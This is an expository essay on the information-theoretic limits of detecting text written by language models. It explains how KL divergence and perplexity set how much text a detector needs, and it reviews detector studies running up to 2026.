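# Varshney, Keskar and Socher on the limits of detecting machine-generated text

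## What problem did the paper pose, and in what terms?

*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* is a five-page paper on how well anyone could distinguish machine-written text from human writing using only the text. Lav Varshney, Nitish Shirish Keskar and Richard Socher of Salesforce Research presented it at the Information Theory and Applications Workshop in February 2020. Their main conclusion is that the better a language model predicts human text, the harder its output is to distinguish from human text, even for the best possible detector. The paper contains no experiments. It derives the main conclusion briefly, restates earlier results about random processes in two numbered theorems, and offers two conjectures that extend the analysis from particular models to an idealised one that copies the statistics of its training data.

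### The setting in 2019

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can write new text by drawing from those probabilities. In February 2019 the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

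Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, outlet and date. They asked paid raters to score propaganda articles for trustworthiness. The average score was 2.19 out of 3 for the human originals and 2.42 for Grover's rewritten versions.

The three Salesforce authors had also helped to build such a model, CTRL (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). It had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text, and its developers described it as the largest that anyone had publicly released. Each training passage began with a control code, a label for its source such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a web address, and users could steer the output by supplying a code. Given an invented CNN web address with a 2007 date and a few words about a US president meeting a British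 prime minister, CTRL produced a report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair, with quotations. Varshney and colleagues reprint this report as their example of generated text. Before releasing CTRL, the team worked through possible malicious uses and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body, to review the plan.

Most work on detection at the time used trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Zellers and colleagues found that the best existing classifiers identified Grover's articles with 73% accuracy, and that a version of Grover adapted for detection reached 92%.

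Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) tried to help human readers. Their tool, GLTR, colours each word by how highly a language model ranked it as the next word: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple for the rest. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow because the usual generation methods favour likely words. Human writers in their samples chose words outside the top hundred about 2.4 times as often as machine text did. Thirty-five students judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Part of that gain may have come from practice or from the short tutorial the students received between rounds.

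Each of these results concerns a particular detector facing particular generators. Solaiman and colleagues expected more generally that, as models improved, their output would come to mimic the true distribution of human text, and methods that use only content would no longer suffice. They suggested drawing on research into the theoretical limits of detecting machine-made images. One of them, Miles Brundage, is among the three people Varshney and colleagues thank for discussions.

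The mathematical approach came from two earlier works. Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, studied a receiver who shares a secret key with a sender and must decide whether a message is genuine or forged. By treating that decision as a statistical test, Maurer derived lower bounds on a forger's chance of success. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, applied the same idea to images produced by generative adversarial networks (GANs). They bounded a detector's errors in terms of the number of pixels and the smallest gap the generator could achieve between its images and real ones. On their account, a generator must be extremely accurate for its high-resolution fakes to escape detection. They left it to later work to state such bounds in the measures people ordinarily use to evaluate GANs. Language models already had a standard measure,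 perplexity, which the 2020 paper connects to detection.

### Measuring the gap between a model and human writing

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes: a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

Q(a₁, a₂, …, aₘ) = q(a₁) × q(a₂ | a₁) × … × q(aₘ | a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

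The program writes by drawing a first token at random according to these probabilities, then a second given the first, and so on. The model distribution, Q, is the set of probabilities that the model gives to all possible texts. The human distribution, P, is the set of probabilities with which human writers produce each text. Anyone who has the model can compute Q, but nobody has a formula for P, so researchers know it only through samples of human writing.

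A toy language with two words, "yes" and "no", can illustrate the remaining definitions. Each word is independent of the ones before it. Human writers choose "yes" with probability P(yes) = 3/4 and "no" with probability P(no) = 1/4. A crude model gives each word a probability of 1/2.

The surprise of a word is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. A word that is certain to come has a surprise of zero, and rarer words have more. Under the human distribution, "yes" has a surprise of 0.288 nats and "no" has 1.386. Entropy is the average surprise of human text when the predictor uses the true human probabilities:

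H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) = 3/4 × 0.288 + 1/4 × 1.386 = 0.562 nats

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the same human text when the model does the predicting. The crude model assigns 1/2 to both words, so each has a surprise of 0.693:

H(P,Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = 3/4 × 0.693 + 1/4 × 0.693 = 0.693 nats

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between the two, the extra surprise that comes from the model's errors:

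D(P||Q) = H(P,Q) − H(P) = 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats

The divergence D(P||Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the human distribution exactly. The order of P and Q matters, and in this example D(Q||P) is 0.144.

Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy:

PPL(P,Q) = exp(H(P,Q)) = exp(0.693) = 2

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing between two equally likely words. A closer model might give "yes" a probability of 2/3 and "no" 1/3.

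| Quantity | Crude model (1/2, 1/2) | Closer model (2/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of human text | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.579 |
| KL divergence | 0.131 | 0.016 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.78 |

The entropy is the same in both columns because it depends only on the human writers. No model can have a perplexity below exp(0.562), about 1.75, because people in this language vary their words that much. The closer model has little room left to improve. In a real language, the probabilities depend on context and the quantities are averages per token over long texts, but the relation between them is the same.

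Varshney and colleagues point out that dividing one model's perplexity by another's cancels the fixed entropy, leaving a ratio that depends only on the difference in their KL divergences. Here the ratio is 2.00 / 1.78, or 1.12. This makes it possible to tell which model is closer to English, and by how much, without knowing the entropy of English, though the entropy is still needed to measure how close either model is in absolute terms.

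Researchers had adopted cross-entropy and perplexity largely because low values seemed to go with text that people judged better. Varshney and colleagues knew of no earlier theorem in which these measures were the answer to a practical question. Their result supplies one, since the KL divergence is the rate per token at which the best detector's misses become rarer as a text gets longer.

### Detection as a test between two sources

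The paper treats a detector as a statistical test that takes a text of n tokens and chooses between two hypotheses, "human" (the text came from P) and "machine" (the text came from Q). Calling human text machine-written is a false alarm, and calling machine-written text human is a miss.

In the toy language, human writers produce the two-word text "yes yes" with probability 9/16, "yes no" and "no yes" with probability 3/16 each, and "no no" with probability 1/16. The crude model produces each of the four texts with probability 1/4. Since the model uses "no" more often than human writers do, a sensible detector treats that word as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

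| Call the text "machine" when it contains | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| two "no"s | 1/16 | 3/4 |
| at least one "no" | 7/16 | 1/4 |

The stricter rule rarely flags human writing but misses three-quarters of the machine's output. The looser rule catches three-quarters of that output but wrongly flags almost half of the human writing. Reducing one error increases the other because both sources can produce all four texts, so any text a detector flags is one that a person sometimes writes too.

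Some lists are better than others, though. A detector that flags only the text "yes no" catches a quarter of the machine's output, as the stricter rule does, but its false alarm probability is 3/16, three times as high. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is the probability of a text x under the human distribution divided by its probability under the model. Flagging x adds P(x) to the false alarm probability and subtracts Q(x) from the miss probability, so the ratio is the false alarm probability added per unit of machine text caught. The ratio is 1/4 for "no no", 3/4 for either mixed text, and 9/4 for "yes yes".

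Suppose that a user will tolerate a certain probability of false alarms. The best detector ranks texts by likelihood ratio, which is a text's probability under the language model divided by its probability in human writing. It flags texts from the highest ratio down until it reaches the user's limit. (If it reaches the limit partway through a group of texts with equal ratios, it flags those some fraction of the time.) A rival detector with the same false alarm probability can only replace some of these texts with others whose ratios are no higher, so it cannot catch more machine-generated text. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved this result for statistical tests in general in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Keskar and colleagues had used a similar comparison in CTRL. To estimate which part of the training data a passage most resembled, they computed its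 probability under each control code and ranked the codes.

Varshney and colleagues fix the false alarm probability at a tolerated level, ε, and study the smallest miss probability that can then be achieved. They mention minimising the overall error rate but do not pursue it, since that requires assuming how much of the text in circulation comes from machines. Fixing the false alarm probability suits a setting such as a school, where a wrong accusation is harmful and nobody knows how many essays are machine-written.

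Nobody can run the ideal test on real language, because it requires P, but it sets a limit on every other test. If the best test on two-word texts misses three in four machine texts at a false alarm probability of 1/16, then any classifier, and any reader with or without a colouring tool, misses at least as many at that level if they have only the same two words to go on. More training data or a better design cannot change this.

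One detector's failure does not prove a limit on detection. Zellers and colleagues tested several detectors on articles from their largest Grover model. BERT-Large, a widely used text classifier with 340 million parameters, reached 68% accuracy. A Grover detector of about the same size reached 80%, and the largest Grover detector reached 92%. Anyone who tried only BERT would have missed most of the available signal and might have concluded that the articles were close to undetectable.

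### What the test leaves out

Varshney and colleagues give misinformation as their reason for studying detection, but their test concerns only where a text came from. Practical systems for finding fake news often check whether a text is factually correct. The researchers call such evidence semantic side information, discuss it briefly, and leave open how to use knowledge of meaning in such a statistical test.

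The gap matters because a text's origin is a poor guide to its truth. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, had Grover answer questions about CNN stories and labelled the answers true or false. Their classifier could detect even a single machine-written sentence in a human article with high accuracy, but when they trained it to separate false answers from true ones, its accuracy was 71%. On New York Times articles that they falsified by changing two negations in each, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. The language models did not change their style when producing falsehoods, as people tend to do when they lie. A perfect detector of machine text would therefore flag an honest writer's use of an editing assistant along with a propagandist's machine-written fabrications, and would pass any falsehood that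 a person wrote without a machine.

The formulation also excludes evidence from outside the text. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that online platforms look at how long a passage took to write and how many accounts share an internet address. These signals remain available however closely Q approaches P. The formulation also takes Q as the developer trained it and does not consider watermarks, which are signals the developer deliberately adds to the output.

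## How does perplexity determine how much text a detector needs?

For a text x of n independent tokens, the log-likelihood ratio ln P(x)/Q(x) is a sum with one term per token, where P is the human distribution and Q is the model's. On human text each term averages D(P||Q), so over a long text the sum is close to nD(P||Q). Nearly every long human text is therefore about exp(nD(P||Q)) times as probable under P as under Q.

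A user who tolerates a false alarm probability of ε needs a detector that passes human texts with a total probability of at least 1 − ε. The model can produce these texts too, but with probabilities smaller by a factor of about exp(nD(P||Q)). Whichever human texts the detector passes, machine text with a total probability of about (1 − ε) exp(−nD(P||Q)) gets through with them. A detector that passes only texts with a likelihood ratio of roughly exp(nD(P||Q)) or more achieves this rate, and none can beat it. Varshney and colleagues write the smallest possible miss probability, β, as

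β ≐ exp(−nD(P||Q)) = exp(−n(H(P,Q) − H(P)))

The dotted equals sign means that both sides shrink at the same exponential rate. The first half is Stein's lemma, a standard result. The second half, which replaces the divergence with cross-entropy minus entropy, is the 2020 paper's own step. The tolerance ε does not appear in the exponent, so in the long run the probability of a miss shrinks at the same exponential rate whether a user accepts 10% or 1% false alarms.

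### A worked example

Setting exp(−nD(P||Q)) to 1% gives n = ln(100)/D(P||Q), or about 4.6 divided by the divergence. The table applies this formula to three models under two assumptions about the entropy of human text.

| Cross-entropy (nats) | Perplexity | Tokens needed if H(P) = 3.0 | Tokens needed if H(P) = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.40 | 30.0 | 12 | 5 |
| 3.10 | 22.2 | 46 | 8 |
| 3.01 | 20.3 | 461 | 9 |

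If the entropy is 3.0 nats, no model can have a perplexity below 20.1. The last model is close to that minimum. Its perplexity is only a third lower than the first model's, but a detector needs about forty times as much text to identify its output. If the entropy is 2.5 nats, all three models are far above the minimum of 12.2, and nine tokens are enough for any of them.

Perplexity alone therefore does not determine how much text a detector needs, because nobody knows the entropy H(P) exactly and it differs between writers. But a divergence cannot be negative, so H(P) is at most 3.01, the best model's cross-entropy. The first model's divergence must then be at least 0.39, so 12 tokens are enough to detect it whatever the true entropy. The best model's divergence could be zero, so its perplexity does not guarantee that any number of tokens is enough.

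These first-order figures account only for the exponential rate, and the terms they leave out can matter a good deal for short texts. In the toy language of "yes" and "no", the crude model's divergence is 0.131 nats, so the formula gives 35 words. But a direct calculation shows that a detector needs about 80 to keep both misses and false alarms to 1%.

### When false alarms have to shrink

The formula applies when the false-alarm rate is held fixed and the miss rate falls as the text gets longer. A school might instead want to accept a fixed miss rate and make wrongful accusations rarer as essays get longer. The exponent is then D(Q||P), with the two distributions swapped. Computing it requires the probability that human writers would produce the machine's text, which perplexity does not measure.

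The two exponents can differ greatly, so a model with a terrible perplexity can still produce text that is easy to mistake for a person's. Suppose that human writers choose "yes" three times in four, as before, and a broken model always writes "yes". The model gives "no" a probability of zero, so its perplexity on human text is infinite. A detector that flags only texts that are all "yes" always catches the model. But a person writes such a text of n words with probability (3/4)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate falls at only 0.288 nats per word and takes 17 words to drop below 1%.

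### Text whose tokens depend on each other

Real tokens are not independent. Varshney and colleagues argue that assuming independence only makes the test easier, so the result for independent tokens bounds the realistic case, but this is not true in general.

Suppose human writers use two symbols and repeat the last symbol 90% of the time, while a model tosses a fair coin for every symbol. Both use each symbol half the time, so a detector that treated the symbols as independent could only guess which source produced a text. A detector that compares neighbouring symbols can tell the sources apart because the human text has longer runs. The model's cross-entropy on the human text is 0.69 nats per symbol and the entropy of that text is 0.33, so the sources are 0.37 nats per symbol apart and the detector needs about 13 symbols to bring misses down to 1%.

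Dependence between words can also make detection harder, so the independent case is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difficulty. If two sources draw independent words but write each word twice, the second copy adds no evidence and the divergence per written word halves.

The paper's main conclusion also holds for text whose words depend on one another. For such text, the exponent is the divergence rate, the value that (1/n) ln P(x)/Q(x) approaches as a human text gets longer, provided that it settles on one value. Since cross-entropy and entropy both account for context, the exponent is still the difference between them, as in the coin example. This requires human language to be stationary (its statistics do not drift along the text) and ergodic (one long text is enough to reveal them). The paper adopts both as approximations.

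In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) prove that their tests' errors fall exponentially with the length of a finite text, even when every token depends on all earlier ones. The proof assumes that the sources stay a minimum distance apart. Their general bound is very loose. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two known models 0.1 nats apart, it requires more than ten million tokens, while 30 to 150 tokens were usually enough for stable performance in their experiments against human text.

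### Models built by counting

In the second part of the 2020 paper, Varshney and colleagues analyze how detectable a language model would be if it copied the statistics of its training data. Such a model finds every place where the last k tokens occur in the training text and predicts each next token in proportion to how often it followed them there. If "on the other" occurs 200 times and "hand" follows it 150 times, the model gives "hand" a probability of 3/4. This is a Markov model of order k. Varshney and colleagues consider neural language models part of the broader Markov family because they also use a limited context.

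The analysis starts from a bound that Imre Csiszár and Zsolt Talata proved in 2010. It uses Ornstein's d-bar distance. To find this distance, pair texts from the two sources so that they agree in as many positions as possible; the distance is the average share of positions in which they still differ. For a training text of m tokens, and an order k that grows with the logarithm of m, the distance between the true source and the counted model is eventually at most

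(constant) × γ(k) + 1/m^(1/2 − μ)

where γ(k) measures how much tokens more than k places back still affect the next one, and μ is a small positive number. As Talata (2013), in *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation*, explains, the first term is the error from cutting off the context and the second comes from estimating probabilities from a finite sample. A longer context reduces the first error, but each context then occurs less often in the training text.

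Besides stationarity and ergodicity, the bound needs two assumptions about language. Every token must have at least some minimum probability, p, after every context, and the influence of distant tokens must fade fast enough for the sum of all the γ(k) to be finite. Neither is obviously true of English, where grammar makes some words nearly impossible in some contexts and a name from the first page can reappear on the last. Some such restriction is unavoidable because, as *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) points out, Markov models cannot approximate stationary ergodic sources in general under this distance.

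The bound also covers only very short contexts. For the second term to vanish, k must stay below half of ln m divided by |ln p|. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, p is at most 1/50,000, so even 100 billion training tokens allow a context of only one token. Neural models can use far longer contexts because they generalise between similar passages instead of counting exact matches. The theorem describes an idealised learner, so it gives little information about GPT-2 or its successors.

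### The two conjectures

The Csiszár–Talata bound limits a distance, while the error exponent is a divergence. An inequality due to Katalin Marton shows that a small divergence implies a small d-bar distance, but the paper needs the converse. For single draws from a finite alphabet there is one, the reverse Pinsker inequality:

D(P||Q) ≤ |P − Q|² / Q_min

Here |P − Q| is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and Q_min is the smallest probability under Q. Marton (2015), in *Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities in discrete product spaces*, proves an inequality of this form and notes that no version can hold uniformly for all Q. Applying the inequality directly to whole texts would not help, because the probability of the least likely text shrinks exponentially with length.

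Conjecture 1 is a version for sequences, in which the divergence between two m-token texts is at most a constant times the square of their d-bar distance. Conjecture 2 combines this with the Csiszár–Talata bound to cap the error exponent for the counted model. If it held, it would limit how fast any detector's misses could fall, and the limit would depend on the language and the amount of training data.

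Conjecture 1 is false as printed. For sequences of tosses from a fair coin and from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the d-bar distance is 0.1 at any length, but the divergence grows by 0.0204 nats per toss. With a constant of 1,000, the conjectured limit on the divergence is 10 nats, which it passes after 490 tosses. With a larger constant, it still passes the limit, but after more tosses. The obvious repair is to divide the divergence by the length, as in Marton's inequality.

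The repaired version fails too. Suppose one source produces fair bits and the other produces blocks of L bits. In each block, all but the last bit are fair, and the last matches the parity of the others (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones) 90% of the time. With the best pairing, the two sources differ only in the last bit of a block, and only 40% of the time, so the d-bar distance is at most 0.4/L. The divergence is 0.51 nats per block, or 0.51/L per bit. The square of the distance shrinks as 1/L² and the divergence only as 1/L, so no constant multiple of the squared distance can bound the divergence for every L. At L = 100 the constant would have to be about 320. Every bit has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever came before it, so tiny probabilities don't cause the failure. It happens because the distance counts how many symbols would have to change, whereas a detector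 can use a pattern that runs across the whole block.

Conjecture 2 as printed has the same problem with length. For a source of fair bits, each of the 2ᵏ contexts in the counted model adds about half a nat to the total divergence on average, however large m is. The total therefore grows with k, while the conjectured upper bound falls to zero. Read per token, Conjecture 2 is consistent with this example. The parity blocks do not refute that version either, because it covers only models counted from a source with fading memory, a much narrower class than the arbitrary pairs in Conjecture 1.

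Neither conjecture appears to have been proved or refuted in print. The closest results use a different measure of difference, or a distance instead of its square. For sources with weak enough dependence, Marton bounds the divergence by a sum of squared differences between the two sources' probabilities for each symbol given all the others. In the parity blocks, this sum includes a difference at every position, while the d-bar distance counts only one. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels*, prove bounds for sufficiently regular distributions that are proportional to a transport distance, not its square. They also bound differences in entropy by a multiple of the d-bar distance. A proportional bound would be consistent with the parity example, but it would limit detection much less. At a distance of 0.01, using the distance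 instead of its square would raise the ceiling on the exponent a hundredfold if the constants were the same.

### Total variation and the argument over impossibility

Later theorists mostly used a different measure, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two sources give to any one set of texts. A detector flags a set of texts, so the share of machine text it catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance. For the crude toy model, the distance is 0.25 on one-word texts and 0.31 on two-word texts.

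Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of machine text caught against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. Averaging the largest possible catch rate over all false alarm rates gives

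AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.1 the best possible detector scores at most 0.595, barely better than guessing, and with 1% false alarms it catches at most 11% of machine text. Catching 90% at that false alarm rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two sources, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the distance falling as models improve. To test this, Sadasivan and colleagues trained small neural networks on three-token sequences from an artificial source, where they could compute the distance exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source. They also tested the four sizes of GPT-2. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the resulting patterns in GPT-2's output with those in WebText, a collection of web pages. The estimated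 distance fell with model size at every sequence length they tried. This evidence is weaker because merging tokens discards most of what distinguishes two texts and can only reduce the true distance. Two models could therefore look equally close to human text after this grouping and still differ widely in their choice of words.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one passage. Someone investigating a suspected bot, for example, can collect hundreds of posts from the same account. Given n independent passages from one source, the total variation distance between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the sources are identical. If the distance for a single passage is δ, the number of passages needed scales as 1/δ², so halving the distance quadruples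 the number needed. For related passages, they add a term for dependence, because ten posts on one topic provide less evidence than ten unrelated posts.

The 1/δ² figure is the worst case, although Varshney, Keskar and Socher state it as a requirement. The coins with 50% and 60% heads are 0.1 apart on a single toss, and a detector needs about 530 tosses to keep both error rates to 1%. If a model matches human writing except that one passage in ten contains a phrase no person would write, the distance is again 0.1. But a detector then has a 99% chance of seeing the phrase within 44 passages, and the phrase never causes a false alarm.

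The exponent nD(P||Q) already accounts for both sides of this argument. A better model makes D(P||Q) smaller, so detection takes more text, and a longer text compensates by making n larger. Pinsker's inequality relates this exponent to total variation distance. For independent tokens, the distance between human and machine texts of n tokens is at most the square root of nD(P||Q)/2. For the best model in the worked example, with a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the distance is at most 0.1 for two tokens and 0.5 for 50 tokens, which limits AUROC to 0.595 and 0.875 respectively. Total variation distance therefore depends on both the model and the text length. The same inequality gives the scaling in Chakraborty and colleagues. If the total variation distance between human and machine passages is δ, their divergence is at least 2δ², so by the 2020 formula a detector needs at most 4.6/(2δ²)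 passages, or 230 when δ is 0.1.

The 2020 formula applies only as texts grow long, but the same divergence, D(P||Q), also limits a detector's accuracy at every length. Radvand and colleagues show that for a text of n independent tokens, any detector's false alarm and miss probabilities add up to at least ½ exp(−nD(P||Q)). For the model with a divergence of 0.01, the two probabilities must total at least 18% on a text of 100 tokens, and a detector needs at least 322 tokens to keep each at or below 1%.

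## Have better models become harder to detect?

The earliest evidence comes from the four sizes of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on how often words and word pairs occur, to distinguish each model's output from web pages. Its accuracy was 88% on the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, and 74% on the largest, with 1.5 billion. When the models chose only among their more likely words, accuracy was 97% and 93%. In both cases accuracy fell with size, as the 2020 theorem would predict if larger models have lower perplexity.

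The 74% partly reflects a weak classifier, though. A second detector, which used the neural network RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest model. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. An accuracy of a therefore implies that the distance is at least 2a − 1, which is 0.48 for 74% and 0.90 for 95%. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that low accuracy does not, conversely, show that the distance is small. The detector may be weak, as BERT was on Grover's articles.

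In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Claude 4. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output had an AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the genre. On the same passages, three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) scored 0.96 or higher.

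### Tests of 2026 models

The research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products in June 2026 on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all written before 2022 and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. For the machine text, the testers showed a model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. They then gave the same model a prompt of a few words, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", to get a second piece on the same topic.

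| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations of an author missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

The detectors caught almost everything the models wrote from a plain prompt. They missed imitations more often, especially in scientific writing, where each detector missed between 24% and 29%. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Some of these misses were "Mixed" labels, which Pangram and GPTZero can give and which Epoch AI counted as failures. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. The clean record on human text also leaves some uncertainty, since a detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 495 independent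 passages.

Newer models have not made detection much harder. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, pooled more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. The detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model given only the text and a set of instructions. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind. The detectors may have seen some of these public texts in training, but their accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on 200 stories that postdate their training data.

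As language models have improved, they have also become better detectors. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. Current models can also often tell each other's writing apart. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so these models have not converged on a single style, human or otherwise.

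Testing whether the text itself has become harder to detect requires a fixed detector. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compares three generations of language models, each as both writer and detector. Second-generation detectors had an accuracy of about 62% on text from the first two generations and 58% on text from the third. Third-generation detectors also did worst on text from their own generation. These results are in the direction one would expect from the 2020 paper, but a detector with only 58% accuracy misses so much that a small drop is weak evidence about the text.

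A good detector can also fail on particular subjects. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs and paragraphs from mathematical papers written before 2022 and had language models fill the gaps. Using text extracted from the PDF, Pangram 4 labelled only 32% of the proofs by leading models as AI or mixed. Resetting its threshold to allow one false alarm in a thousand raised this to 66%, and a detector that the researchers trained on images of the page caught 92%. On passages from the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Pangram labelled at most a quarter as AI or mixed. The researchers' own detectors also did worse on these models but improved after a little retraining, so the models' mathematical writing still differs from human writing, though a detector may need examples of it to find the difference.

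Detectors can catch most long texts even if the gap between model and human text is very small per token. The documents that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words, or roughly 1,000 tokens. If the log-likelihood ratio is approximately normally distributed, a divergence of 0.016 nats per token would be enough for an ideal detector to catch 97% of such texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. A model with that divergence would have a perplexity within 2% of the lowest possible. Real detectors are not ideal, so the true gap is probably larger, but their success does not show that the models predict human text badly.

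### Base models and assistants

The models in these tests also differ from the ones whose perplexity developers usually measure, which are base models trained only to predict text. Before release, developers usually train a base model further on example answers and human ratings to turn it into an assistant. This instruction tuning rewards answers that people find helpful and polished, whether or not they use words as often as human writers do.

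The theorem applies to whichever distribution produced the text, so for an assistant the relevant divergence is between human writing and the assistant's output. In the toy language, human writers use "yes" 75% of the time and the closer model uses it two-thirds of the time. Suppose that model learns from raters to use it 95% of the time. The divergence rises from 0.016 to 0.225 nats per word, and the number of words a detector needs to bring misses down to 1% falls from about 281 to 21. A developer could therefore keep lowering the base model's perplexity and still release assistants that are easy to detect.

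Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, compared base and instruction-tuned models. They took the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages, had a model continue it, and submitted only the continuation to GPTZero and Pangram. The table gives the average probability of human authorship that each detector assigned to continuations from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

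| Detector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

They found similar gaps for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and when the opening sentence came from a machine.

A second comparison covered five kinds of writing, from news to college essays. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their tuned versions the same human-written openings, kept the continuations close to the human length, and filtered out garbled base-model text. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The researchers also measured how much of each text matched runs of words in a large collection of writing from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, human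 continuations overlapped most with the collection and tuned models' continuations least. This measure uses no detector, so the difference between base and tuned models cannot come only from how companies trained their detectors.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, identified some of the patterns behind this difference. They gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts and compared the models' continuations with the originals. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates. GPT-4o used the word "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and in 23% of its texts.

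Base-model text can be distinguished from human writing, even when commercial detectors classify it as human. Xu and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly pick up traces of instruction tuning. Reinhart and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on grammatical features to recognise one base model at a time. Its accuracy was around 75%, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.5 between human and model text in 500-word passages. A more flexible classifier did better, but neither carried over well to new material. Versions trained on base-model text did no better than guessing on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5.

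A fairer test of the 2020 prediction compares base models of different quality. The GPT-2 results fit the prediction, and detection rates were lower for larger base models in a small test reported in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026). But Reinhart and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was no closer to human style than the 8-billion-parameter version. The 66 features they measured capture only part of what distinguishes two texts, so the larger model could still be closer to human writing overall.

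### How the program picks its words

Even a base model's output may not follow the model distribution, Q. Sampling settings determine how a program chooses each word from the model's probabilities. Many settings exclude the least likely words at each step and redistribute their probability among the rest. This avoids odd or garbled phrases, but it also excludes words that people sometimes use.

Suppose the excluded words make up 5% of human usage. A human text of 100 tokens then has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. A detector that knows the model and the setting can flag every text without these words, which catches all of the machine text with a false alarm rate of 0.6%, however low the model's perplexity. This helps explain why the simple GPT-2 classifier did better when the models sampled only from more likely words.

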